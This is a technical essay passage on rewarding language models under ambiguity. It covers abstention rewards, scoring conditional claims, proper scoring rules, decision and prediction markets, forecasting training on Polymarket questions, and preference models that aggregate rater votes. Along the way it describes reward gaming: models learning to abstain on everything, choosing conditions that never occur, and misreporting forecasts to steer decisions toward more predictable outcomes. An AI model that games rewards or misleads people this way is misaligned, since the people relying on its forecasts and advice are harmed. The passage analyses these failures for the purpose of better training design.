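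Arora, Liu and colleagues had more success in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026). Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *c* for abstaining, where *c* lies between 0 and 1. Answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds *c*. This is Reinforced Hesitation on a different scale, with *c* = λ/(1 + λ), so *c* = 0.8 corresponds to λ = 4. They trained one model at five values of *c* and added a sentence to each problem to match the value used. For *c* = 0.8, it was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

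Ordinary training often failed with this reward. A model that rarely succeeds can collect *c* reliably by giving up, and once all of its attempts give up, their rewards are equal and it stops learning. One small model trained with *c* = 0.4 ended up abstaining on every training problem. Arora and colleagues therefore replaced the average reward with a different objective:

(1 − *c*) × log P(correct) + *c* × log(1 − P(wrong))

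The logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number, so this objective keeps pushing the model towards correct answers even when they have become rare. On recent AIME problems, switching from the boldest instruction to the most cautious one reduced wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while correct answers fell by only about 3 percentage points. The cautious model still solved fewer than one problem in five, but it had mostly stopped presenting failed attempts as answers.

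The driving result depends partly on the assumption that training maximises the average reward, which the new objective does not do. With *c* = 0 and enough attempts per prompt, the best policy is to say "right" 70 per cent of the time and "left" 30 per cent. With *c* = 0.8, it is about 37 per cent "right", 10 per cent "left" and 53 per cent "I don't know". The model therefore still gives the less common answer sometimes, but somebody in Britain who gets a direct answer will still usually get the wrong one.

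### Doubt about the fact and doubt about the asker

A model asked "In what year did Sweden switch to driving on the right?" might be 70 per cent sure of the correct answer, 1967. Its chance of earning the reward is then 0.7, the same as for "right" in the driving example, so the threshold λ/(1 + λ) gives the same result for both questions.

The doubt about Sweden is about a fact, so a search could raise the model's confidence to nearly 100 per cent. "I don't know" is a reasonable answer there if a mistake would be serious. But a model could have learned the traffic law of every country and still have only a 70 per cent chance of matching the stored answer about which side to drive on, because it is missing a fact about the asker. Answering "I don't know" to that question would leave out the useful information it does have.

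The average rewards for the driving question show what a penalty does:

| Reply | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| "Left" | 0.3 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Right in France, left in Britain" | 0 | −1 | −5 |

As λ rises past about 2.3, the best policy switches from always saying "right" to always saying "I don't know". That may well be an improvement, since no driver is told the wrong side of the road. But the reply that names both cases is never the best. It earns the same as "I don't know" when λ is zero and less at every positive λ, because an exact matcher counts it as a wrong answer. Asking which country the driver is in would earn no more, unless the developer made a separate rule for clarifying questions.

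Tests of these methods can have the same problem. Arora and colleagues also tried their mathematics-trained model on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones a model should decline. Some of the questions it should decline are ambiguous or out of date, and one dataset is Zhang and Choi's *SituatedQA*. The model's score rose from 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one, on a combined measure of whether it abstains when it should and only then, where 1 is perfect. Some of the caution learned on mathematics carried over, which is encouraging. But for this model only the exact reply "I don't know" counted as abstaining. On the question about when states were last created, a reply giving one date for the United States and another for Nigeria would have counted as a failure to abstain, although most people would find it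 more helpful than "I don't know".

### Storing several answers

When a question has several valid answers, a developer could store more than one in the answer key. *A²Search* (2025) argues that storing only one gives models "inappropriate training signals". Its method automatically collects alternative answers, checks them against evidence and gives credit for more than one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 48.4 per cent on four sets of multi-step questions, slightly above the 46.2 per cent of an earlier 32-billion-parameter system.

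When a question has several stored answers, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) sets the reward to the share of them that the response covers. If "right" and "left" were both stored, a plain "right" would earn 0.5 and a reply that names both cases would earn 1, which reverses their ranking in the driving example. When a question has only one stored answer, the reward falls if the model adds others, so that it doesn't learn to list every possibility for every question.

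Somebody still has to notice that a question needs more than one answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* points out that extra answers arise naturally when annotators disagree, but annotators who all live in a country that drives on the right won't disagree about which side to drive on. Their answer key would list only "right", and a reply that covered both cases would lose marks for including "left".

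The reward also compares only the answers, since the stored set doesn't record who each one is for. "Left in France, right in Britain" contains both stored answers and would earn full marks, although it assigns each answer to the wrong country. To catch the mistake, the verifier would have to check each answer together with its condition.

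## How can a claim of the form "if this, then that" be scored?

"Right in France, left in Britain" combines two conditional claims. If the asker is in London, the British half is correct, but the French half is harder to mark because its condition is false. Claims about the future raise the same problem. For example, a verifier needs a rule for scoring "If the central bank raises interest rates in March, house prices will fall by June" when the bank leaves rates alone.

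### Why "true" and "false" don't work

Textbook logic treats "if A, then B" as a *material conditional*, which is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. Suppose the claim is "if the bank raises rates, prices will fall", and that the bank has a 10 per cent chance of raising rates and prices have a 30 per cent chance of falling if it does. The claim is false only if rates rise and prices don't fall, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. It therefore has a 93 per cent chance of counting as true, even though prices probably wouldn't fall if the bank did raise rates.

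A reward based on this reading would rank claims badly. The condition in "If the bank leaves rates alone, mortgage costs will hardly change" might be 90 per cent likely, and the claim might be right 85 per cent of the time when the condition holds. It would then be false with probability 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 and earn the reward 86.5 per cent of the time, less often than the poor claim about house prices. A model that could choose its own conditions would do better with "If the bank triples rates in March, house prices will double by June", so training would push it towards conditions that never occur.

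The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001, revised June 2025) explains why logicians still read "if" as the material conditional. If all you know about two balls in a bag is that at least one is red, you can be sure that if the first isn't red, the second is, and the material conditional gets this right. According to the entry, its main defects appear when people are unsure whether a condition is true, as they usually are about everyday matters, but not in mathematics. For example, on this reading, somebody who thinks the Republicans will probably lose an election must also think it likely that if they win, they will double income tax.

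The philosopher H. P. Grice defended the material conditional by arguing that such claims are true but misleading to say. The entry objects that the problem already arises with belief, because a sensible person can expect the Republicans to lose and still not believe the claim about tax.

Robert Stalnaker proposed a different test. If nobody touches a wire, the claim "If you touch that wire, you will get a shock" is still true if you get a shock in a situation where you do touch it and everything else differs as little as possible from reality. This matches how people argue about such claims, but a verifier can't observe that situation. It could inspect the wire, but there is no check that simple for a claim about house prices after a rate rise that never happened.

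Ernest Adams's account asks how confident someone should be in a conditional, and leaves aside what would make it true. The answer is the *conditional probability*, the probability of the second part on the supposition that the first part holds:

P(prices fall | rates rise) = P(rates rise and prices fall) ÷ P(rates rise) = 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.30

This gives the sensible answer of 30 per cent instead of 93. David Lewis proved in 1976 that no ordinary statement always has exactly this probability, so a verifier cannot score the claim by looking up whether such a statement is true. His finding is known as a triviality result because the only exceptions are trivially simple cases.

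In simplified form, the argument is this. Suppose there were such a statement, X. If X is true whenever rates don't rise, its probability is at least 90 per cent, when it should be 30. If X is false in some of the cases where rates don't rise, someone certain that prices would fall after a rise could still doubt X, when their confidence in it should be 100 per cent. So in either case X can have the wrong probability.

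Philosophers still dispute what conditionals mean, and some have looked for ways around Lewis's result. But a developer can't make the average mark equal the conditional probability by storing "true" or "false" for every conditional claim.

### Calling off the bet

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti compared a conditional claim to a bet that applies only if its condition holds. *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (Gilio, Over and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "If the coin is spun, I bet it comes up heads." The bettor wins if somebody spins the coin and it lands heads, and loses if it lands tails. If nobody spins it, the bet is void and the bettor gets the stake back.

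The fair price of such a bet is the conditional probability. Suppose a ticket costs *v*, pays 1 if rates rise and prices fall, pays nothing if rates rise and prices don't fall, and gives a refund if rates don't rise. At a fair price, the expected gain is zero:

0.03 × (1 − *v*) + 0.07 × (0 − *v*) + 0.90 × (*v* − *v*) = 0

The refund removes the last term, so *v* = 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.30. The chance of a rate rise affects how often the bet counts, but not its value.

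A verifier can use the same rule by scoring the forecast about prices only if rates rise. The rule would also solve the problem with the driving answer. For an asker in London, the verifier scores the British half and ignores the French half, so "Right in France, left in Britain" gets full marks and the version with the countries swapped gets none. The verifier scores the French half when someone in France asks. This depends on the training data recording where each asker is, which it doesn't do when the context is hidden.

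If the developer fixes the condition in the prompt and it doesn't occur, all the attempts get the same reward, so GRPO makes no update. But if the model can choose a different condition in each attempt, and forecasting errors earn a negative reward while void forecasts earn 0, the void forecasts get the best rewards in the group. The model again learns to choose conditions that never occur. The developer should either set the condition or leave void attempts out of the comparison.

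### Rewarding honest probabilities

Once the condition holds, the verifier still has to score a probability against a single event. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out that paying a forecaster $5 whatever they say meets this definition, since an honest report earns as much as any other. A useful rule must be *strictly* proper, meaning that every other report has a worse expected score.

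The Brier score is strictly proper. It is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the forecaster's true belief is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice is *p* = *q*. These are the expected scores when the true chance of a price fall after a rate rise is 30 per cent:

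| Forecast | Score if prices fall | Score if they don't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 93% | 0.005 | 0.865 | 0.607 |

A proper score also removes the incentive to give everybody the majority answer. If a developer asks for the probability that an unknown driver should keep right, and 70 per cent of drivers should, the model scores best on average by answering 70 per cent.

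The weakness is that the model learns little from each forecast. If the conditions are as unlikely as the rate rise, about 900 of every 1,000 forecasts are void. Prices fall in about 30 of the remaining 100. Those 100 cases are far too few to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. Someone who always says 40 per cent when the truth is 30 has an expected score only 0.01 worse than someone who says 30, while the difference on a single case has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The better forecaster's lead reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 scored cases, or about 3,400 forecasts.

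### Correlation instead of effect

A perfect conditional forecast can still mislead someone who has to decide what to do. Central banks don't raise rates at random, and they may be more likely to do so when the housing market is hot. These invented figures for 1,000 meetings show what can happen:

| Housing market | Meetings with a rate rise | Prices then fell | Meetings without a rise | Prices then fell |
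|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 80 | 20 (25%) | 120 | 12 (10%) |
| Calm | 20 | 10 (50%) | 780 | 312 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 30 (30%) | 900 | 324 (36%) |

A rate rise makes house prices more likely to fall in both kinds of market. But overall, prices fall less often after a rise, because most rises happen in hot markets, where prices rarely fall. A model without data on the state of the market gets its best score by forecasting a 30 per cent chance of a fall if rates rise and 36 per cent if they don't. Both forecasts are accurate, but a banker who took the difference between them as the effect of a rise would conclude that raising rates supports house prices.

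The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, makes the same objection to conditional prediction markets, in which people trade called-off bets. If the probability of A given B is 0.9, then A has a 90 per cent chance when you *observe* B, but not necessarily when you *bring about* B. The difference matters a great deal in futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to use the prices in such markets to guide government decisions.

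Bolton Bailey's experiment, based on one of Dynomight's examples, shows how large the gap can be. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59 per cent chance that it is the heads coin, and the organiser reveals which a day before trading closes. Only the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and traders on the other coin get their money back. Before the reveal, coin A is more likely to land heads, but traders priced coin B far above it because a bet on B wins almost every time B is flipped. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will drop, nobody will flip it and its traders will get a refund.

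Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the prices were badly biased but attributes the bias to decisions being made with information that arrived after traders set the price. He proposes holding the market just before the decision and letting people with inside information trade. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he would run a market before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which the bias makes a company keep a chief executive it should dismiss, but calls the example a worst case and the problem rare.

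Hanson's remedy seems sound where the organiser controls the timing and the information, but a developer who trains on old records usually controls neither. In the rate example, adding the state of the housing market to the prompt would let the model give separate forecasts for hot and calm markets, which would remove the bias. But the developer would have to know that the bank had been responding to the housing market, and have a record of the market's state.

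### When the forecast affects the decision

If the decision-maker reads the forecasts, the forecaster can influence which condition comes true, and so which forecasts get scored. Hanson suggested in 1999 that a decision market should void the forecasts about rejected options. Chen and colleagues show why this can reward forecasters for lying.

In one example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates as more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and the market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. The last trader agrees with the wind forecast but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the trader reports this honestly, the company chooses wind. The expected payment is then zero, because the trader hasn't improved the wind forecast and the solar forecast is void. If the trader instead says that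 wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

A single adviser can gain by misreporting in a simpler way, as Tuomas Sandholm and Abraham Othman showed in 2010. Suppose a model advises a patient on two treatments and receives a Brier penalty only for its forecast about the one the patient chooses. Surgery works half the time and rest works 5 per cent of the time. If the model forecasts honestly, the patient chooses surgery, and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the model says that surgery never works but forecasts rest accurately, the patient chooses rest, and the expected penalty is 0.0475. The model therefore gets a lower penalty by steering the patient towards the treatment with the more predictable outcome, even though that treatment fails 95 per cent of the time.

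Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can guarantee an incentive for honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts, because a forecaster loses nothing by lying about an option that nobody will try. The decision-maker must also divide each score by the probability of the choice that produced it, so that rarely chosen options count for more. With both changes, the expected penalty is the same as if the patient tried both treatments. It is 0.25 + 0.0475 = 0.2975 for honest forecasts and 0.5 + 0.0475 = 0.5475 for the lie about surgery.

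Random choice also deals with the correlation problem, since a decision made by lottery can't depend on the state of the housing market. This is why medical researchers assign treatments at random.

Choosing at random means that somebody must sometimes take the option that looks worse. The decision-maker can make this as rare as they like, but the scores then become very erratic. If the patient gets the apparently worse treatment once in 100 cases, the penalty in that case is multiplied by 100. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) identifies the same trade-off, with large worst-case losses for whoever runs the market. For many conditions, random assignment isn't an option. A central bank is unlikely to set interest rates at random, and nobody can randomly assign kidney disease.

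Chen and colleagues also consider asking one expert for a recommendation instead of a set of forecasts. A company that wants the highest expected profit could pay the expert a share of the resulting profit, and it wouldn't need to choose at random. This would work for some tasks, but the company would learn only which option the expert preferred, not how likely either was to succeed.

### Forecasts that change events

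A forecast can also change the event it predicts. If a respected forecaster predicts that savers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, some will do so because of the prediction. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts don't affect the events they predict, and quotes a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that made the assumption explicit.

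Suppose the chance of a run on the bank is 20 per cent plus half of whatever probability the forecaster publishes. A forecast of 40 per cent is honest, because publishing it makes the chance exactly 40 per cent. Its expected Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. A forecast of 0 per cent is wrong, because publishing it makes the chance 20 per cent, but its expected score is 0.20. The forecaster can therefore get a better score by publishing a less accurate forecast that makes the event more predictable.

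That lie helps the bank. But if the chance of a run starts at 30 per cent instead of 20, the honest forecast is 60 per cent and the best-scoring forecast is 100 per cent, which raises the chance to 80 per cent.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is general. The report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. For yes-or-no events, scoring rules can make the best report as close to honest as desired, provided the forecast has only limited influence on the outcome. The paper proves that this is impossible for more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no predictions that avoids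 it.

Training on past events can avoid this problem, since no forecast can change what has already happened. It becomes a concern if developers reward a model for forecasts that people acted on before the outcome was known.

### What training on real outcomes has achieved

Researchers have recently trained language models on large numbers of forecasts with known outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes this as extending RLVR from tasks that a program can check immediately to questions that real-world events answer later.

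In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) started with 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They trained the model on the questions in chronological order and used each only once, because repeating questions would have let it memorise the outcomes. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had resolved.

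The results on 1,265 test questions were:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, combining seven answers | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better in both columns. The trained model beat o1, a leading model of the time that was probably much larger, but the betting market did much better than both.

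Ordinary GRPO made the models overconfident, even though the Brier score is strictly proper, because GRPO divides differences in score by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and in a group of four attempts two forecast 90 per cent and two forecast 100 per cent. If the event happens, the 100 per cent forecasts score better by 0.01. If it doesn't, they score worse by 0.19. The 90 per cent forecasts score better on average, because 0.9 × 0.01 is less than 0.1 × 0.19. But dividing by the standard deviation turns both differences into advantages of +1 and −1. The 100 per cent forecasts then get +1 nine times in ten and −1 once, an average of +0.8, so training rewards overconfidence.

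Turtel and colleagues saw this happen with ordinary GRPO and no other safeguards, when 39.3 per cent of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9 per cent, but that model sometimes switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or wrote gibberish. The best model in the table was trained with ReMax, which also avoids the division, and with penalties for unreadable text.

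A forecaster also needs current information. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment by Jeen and others in which training raised a model's score by 7 points when its prompts included research on the question, but by only 3 points without it. Jeen and others fixed the prompts in advance, whereas Afifi and colleagues let the model run up to three web searches per question during training. They used 2,113 Polymarket questions and three layers of filtering to keep out anything published after the forecast date.

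Their trained model, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, scored 0.254 on 265 test questions. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that was nearly a year old by then, scored 0.256 at about 20 times the cost. Always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.250, slightly better than either model. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out any that market prices showed were nearly settled, but the market still scored 0.189. Training helped more with calibration, where the error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and with finishing the task. The untrained model submitted a forecast for 79 per cent of the questions, and the trained one for nearly all of them.

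Other projects change when the forecasts are made. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models daily on questions about events that haven't happened yet, and reports that three open models improved over successive days. The models can't have seen the outcomes, but the developer has to wait for each reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) has a model forecast the same event on several dates as information accumulates, and uses the final outcome to train the decisions the model made on each date.

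These results show that a model can learn from outcomes that are noisy and slow to arrive, but they are weaker evidence about questions whose context is missing. Polymarket questions have written criteria for deciding the outcome, and the instructions for generating questions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) require a single, indisputable answer. The Polymarket studies also used questions about whether something would happen, such as a diplomatic meeting between Donald Trump and Iran by 30 June, rather than what would happen if something else did.

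### Checking forecasts against each other

A developer can get some information from the void forecasts by checking whether a model's answers fit together. The simplest check in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) asks for the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't, which should add up to about 1. For a conditional forecast, the relevant check is

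P(rates rise and prices fall) = P(rates rise) × P(prices fall | rates rise)

Suppose a model gives 10 per cent for a rate rise and 30 per cent for a price fall if rates rise, but 8 per cent for both happening. The last figure should be 3 per cent. If the model had to trade at these prices, somebody could make a guaranteed profit from it, which is known as a Dutch book. Each full ticket below pays 100 cents if its event happens, and the figures show the trader's gain in cents:

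| Trade with the model | Rates rise, prices fall | Rates rise, prices don't fall | Rates don't rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a ticket on both events for 8 | −92 | +8 | +8 |
| Buy a called-off bet on a price fall for 30 | +70 | −30 | 0 |
| Buy three tenths of a ticket on a rate rise for 3 | +27 | +27 | −3 |
| Total | +5 | +5 | +5 |

The trader gains 5 cents whatever happens, and the size of that sure gain can measure inconsistency. Nobody has to wait until June to calculate it, and it works even if the bank never raises rates.

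*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies such a measure and finds that coherence varies considerably between recent models. Its experiments with one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, suggest that models may be more coherent when they have to reason about related events together. The paper proposes using the guaranteed profit as a training reward for a whole set of forecasts, since a program can calculate it exactly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also proposes training on coherence without stored answers, and reviews earlier work in which more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

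That link makes inconsistency a useful warning sign, but it is a weaker reason to use consistency as the reward. Careful reasoning could make a model both consistent and accurate, whereas training on consistency alone would reward any set of numbers that fit together. For example, a model might give a 10 per cent chance of a rate rise, a 90 per cent chance of a price fall if rates rise, and a 9 per cent chance of both. Those numbers are consistent even if the true conditional probability is 30 per cent.

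## What do human ratings reward when raters imagine different situations?

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key and no later event that shows which response was right, so developers ask people to compare responses. Suppose a parent writes "Suggest something I can bake for my daughter's class", and raters choose between peanut butter biscuits (A) and oat biscuits (B). The parent doesn't say whether the school bans nuts. Of every 100 raters, 60 imagine a school that allows nuts and find A slightly better, with A worth 1 to the parent and B worth 0.9. The other 40 imagine a ban, which makes A worth 0 and B worth 1.

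A wins the vote 60 to 40, but its average worth is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, while B's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. Although all 100 raters judged correctly for the school they had in mind, a reward model trained on their votes will score A higher.

### From votes to scores

Developers usually connect a reward model's scores to the raters' choices with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into the chance of winning a comparison:

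P(A beats B) = exp(score of A) ÷ [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

Here exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a vote of 60 to 40, the best-fitting lead is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

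The formula assumes that each response has one underlying score, the same for every rater and situation, and that votes depart from it only through random noise. Under that assumption, a divided vote can only mean that the two responses are about equally good. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores. Response A would have the same 0.41 lead if all 100 raters had imagined the same school and found the choice difficult.

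### The Borda count

Raters' votes can depend on hidden context, such as the school a rater imagined, the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the scores then rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders responses by their average chance of winning against the others.

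A third response, C, is "Peanut butter biscuits if the school allows nuts, oat biscuits if it doesn't." Suppose this is worth 0.95 to everyone, slightly less than a perfect answer because it takes longer to read. Raters who imagine no ban rank the responses A, C, B, and those who imagine a ban rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Comparisons won | Borda count | Bradley-Terry score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
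| A: peanut butter | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | +0.27 | 0.60 |
| C: both cases | 40% against A, 60% against B | 50% | 0 | 0.95 |
| B: oat | 40% against A, 40% against C | 40% | −0.27 | 0.94 |

The response with the lowest average worth gets the highest score. A response that names both cases scores higher here than with an exact-match answer key, where it scored zero, but it still scores lower than the answer that suits the majority's situation.

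The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of responses, and freedom to give each response any score. A real reward model meets these conditions only roughly, since it is a neural network trained on a limited number of votes.

The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, no small change to any one score can improve the fit. Setting the derivative for one response to zero gives

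total of its predicted chances against the others = total of its observed chances against the others

The scores therefore have to reproduce each response's total but not each separate vote. In the example, they predict that A beats C 57 per cent of the time and beats B 63 per cent of the time. Both observed figures are 60, so A's total is 120 either way. It follows that a response with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score. Suppose instead that X had a higher Borda count than Y but not a higher score. X's predicted chance against every other response would be no better than Y's, and its chance against Y would be at most even. X's predicted total would then be no higher than Y's, which contradicts the equation because X's observed total is higher.

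Developers who use this method are therefore running an election, even if they meant to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences, as An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. The winner need not be the majority's choice. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, option X beats both Y and Z 60 per cent of the time, and Y beats Z 90 per cent of the time. Y's average win rate is 65 per cent and X's is 60, so Y gets the higher score even though X wins both of its head-to-head contests and has the highest average worth. Without Z, X would have come first, so the order of two responses can depend on what else the raters saw.

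### When votes match average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the scores rank responses by average worth if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response, independently of the others. Variation from tired or careless raters might meet this condition, but a nut ban doesn't, because it makes A useless and B slightly better.

The researchers give the example of a chatbot that helps pupils apply to American colleges. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most customers but seriously harms pupils who need the money.

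A better way of fitting the scores wouldn't solve this. Suppose the 40 raters had imagined a teacher who mildly dislikes nuts, so that A is worth 0.9 to the parent and B is worth 1. The votes would be the same, but A's average worth would be 0.96 and B's would be 0.94, so A should win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average worth from comparisons alone, since a vote records which response a rater preferred but not by how much.

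Average worth isn't always the right target. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income pupils but could be useful if a small group held dangerous views very strongly. For the biscuits, the average seems right because it measures the expected benefit to a parent whose school is unknown. Using the average is more open to dispute when raters disagree about values, because there may be no common scale for how much each person's view matters.

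### Learning a spread of scores

A reward model could output a range of scores to show that a response is good in some situations and useless in others. In one version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' *distributional preference learning*, it gives each response a mean score and a standard deviation:

P(A beats B) = Φ[(mean of A − mean of B) ÷ √(variance of A + variance of B)]

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Another version assigns a probability to each of ten fixed scores. The developer can then reward each response based on its score in a bad case, such as the score it exceeds 99 per cent of the time. If the model has learned that A's worth varies widely, this cautious rule will select the oat biscuits.

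The researchers tested the idea on conversations that raters had judged either for helpfulness or for harmlessness, without telling the reward model which criterion applied. Because the type of prompt revealed the criterion, they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then scored 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick chatbots into unsafe answers.

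An ordinary reward model scored the unsafe response higher in 25.1 per cent of the pairs. The ten-score version with the cautious rule did so in 13.4 per cent, and it was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at recognising the more helpful response to harmless prompts (66.2 per cent against 68.2). Without the cautious rule, however, it scored the unsafe response higher in 32.1 per cent, more often than the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from being cautious about disputed responses, and learning the spread helped only by making that caution possible.

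Developers can also use the learned spread to check whether the data lack some context. The visible text explained 63 per cent of the variation in scores when the model trained only on helpfulness votes and 53 per cent when it trained only on harmlessness votes, but 41 per cent when it trained on both.

### Why the spread is hard to identify

Even with this richer model, votes can't uniquely determine the means and standard deviations. Fang and colleagues show that the predicted votes stay the same if you add the same amount to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, a vote of 60 to 40 fits a gap between means of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or a gap of 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10.

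Those two changes alone wouldn't affect which response does better in a bad case. The mild dislike of nuts is a more serious problem because it produces the same votes as a ban. A reward model trained on either set of votes would learn the same spread, so the cautious rule would make the same choice for both.

Fang and colleagues therefore label individual responses as, for example, bad, middling or good, which shows whether each response passes a lower and a higher threshold. The chances of passing the two thresholds are enough to determine a response's mean and standard deviation. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response with an 84 per cent chance of passing the lower one and a 50 per cent chance of passing the higher one must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If its chance of passing the lower one is 98 per cent instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation must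 be 1.

Researchers trained models on about 8,000 comparisons, each judged by several people, and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The Bradley-Terry model was right 71.7 per cent of the time. A model that learned a spread scored 73.2 per cent without the labels and between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent with the labels. On a second test, PPE-P, the Bradley-Terry model scored highest, at 59.3 per cent.

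The coarse labels in these experiments came from other AI models, so some of the gain may come from those models' knowledge. The labels were also based on a single overall score for each response, which can't show that a recipe suits one school and not another. Labels from people who each had a particular school in mind would test the idea better.

Quick choices tend to indicate strong preferences, so the time a rater takes is another clue to how much the choice matters to them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simplified version of the network behind language models can't always learn a new person's preferences from their choices alone, even with unlimited examples. In the paper's analysis, adding response times removes this limitation.

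### Keeping more than one reward model

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models and give each one a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the share of the weight on models that score the first response higher equals the share of raters who preferred it. In the biscuit example, models with 60 per cent of the weight would rank A above B, and the rest would rank B above A.

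They fit the first model to the vote shares and the next to the remaining error, then readjust the weights and repeat. A number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough to reduce the average squared error to ε, regardless of the number of raters.

A single reward model always ranks the same response first, which this measure treats as predicting a vote of 100 to 0. If the real vote is 60 to 40, the model's squared error is at least 0.4² = 0.16. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower average error than any single model could achieve, and adding more than about six brought little further gain. This is a fairly weak test, since the Bradley-Terry formula can turn a single model's scores into a prediction of 60 to 40.

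The set is more useful because the developer can train a separate chatbot on each reward model, then show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights. A random pick would keep the answers varied, but it would give a parent at a nut-free school the peanut butter recipe 60 per cent of the time, so showing both recipes would work much better.

The models in the set don't necessarily represent real groups or situations. If raters split evenly on two questions, the vote shares are the same whether the same people voted together both times or the two splits were unrelated. Halpern and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true mixture from such data, so they look for any set that matches the votes.

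### What a split vote means

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split fits at least three quite different groups of raters. Asking the same person twice and letting people decline to choose can tell these groups apart.

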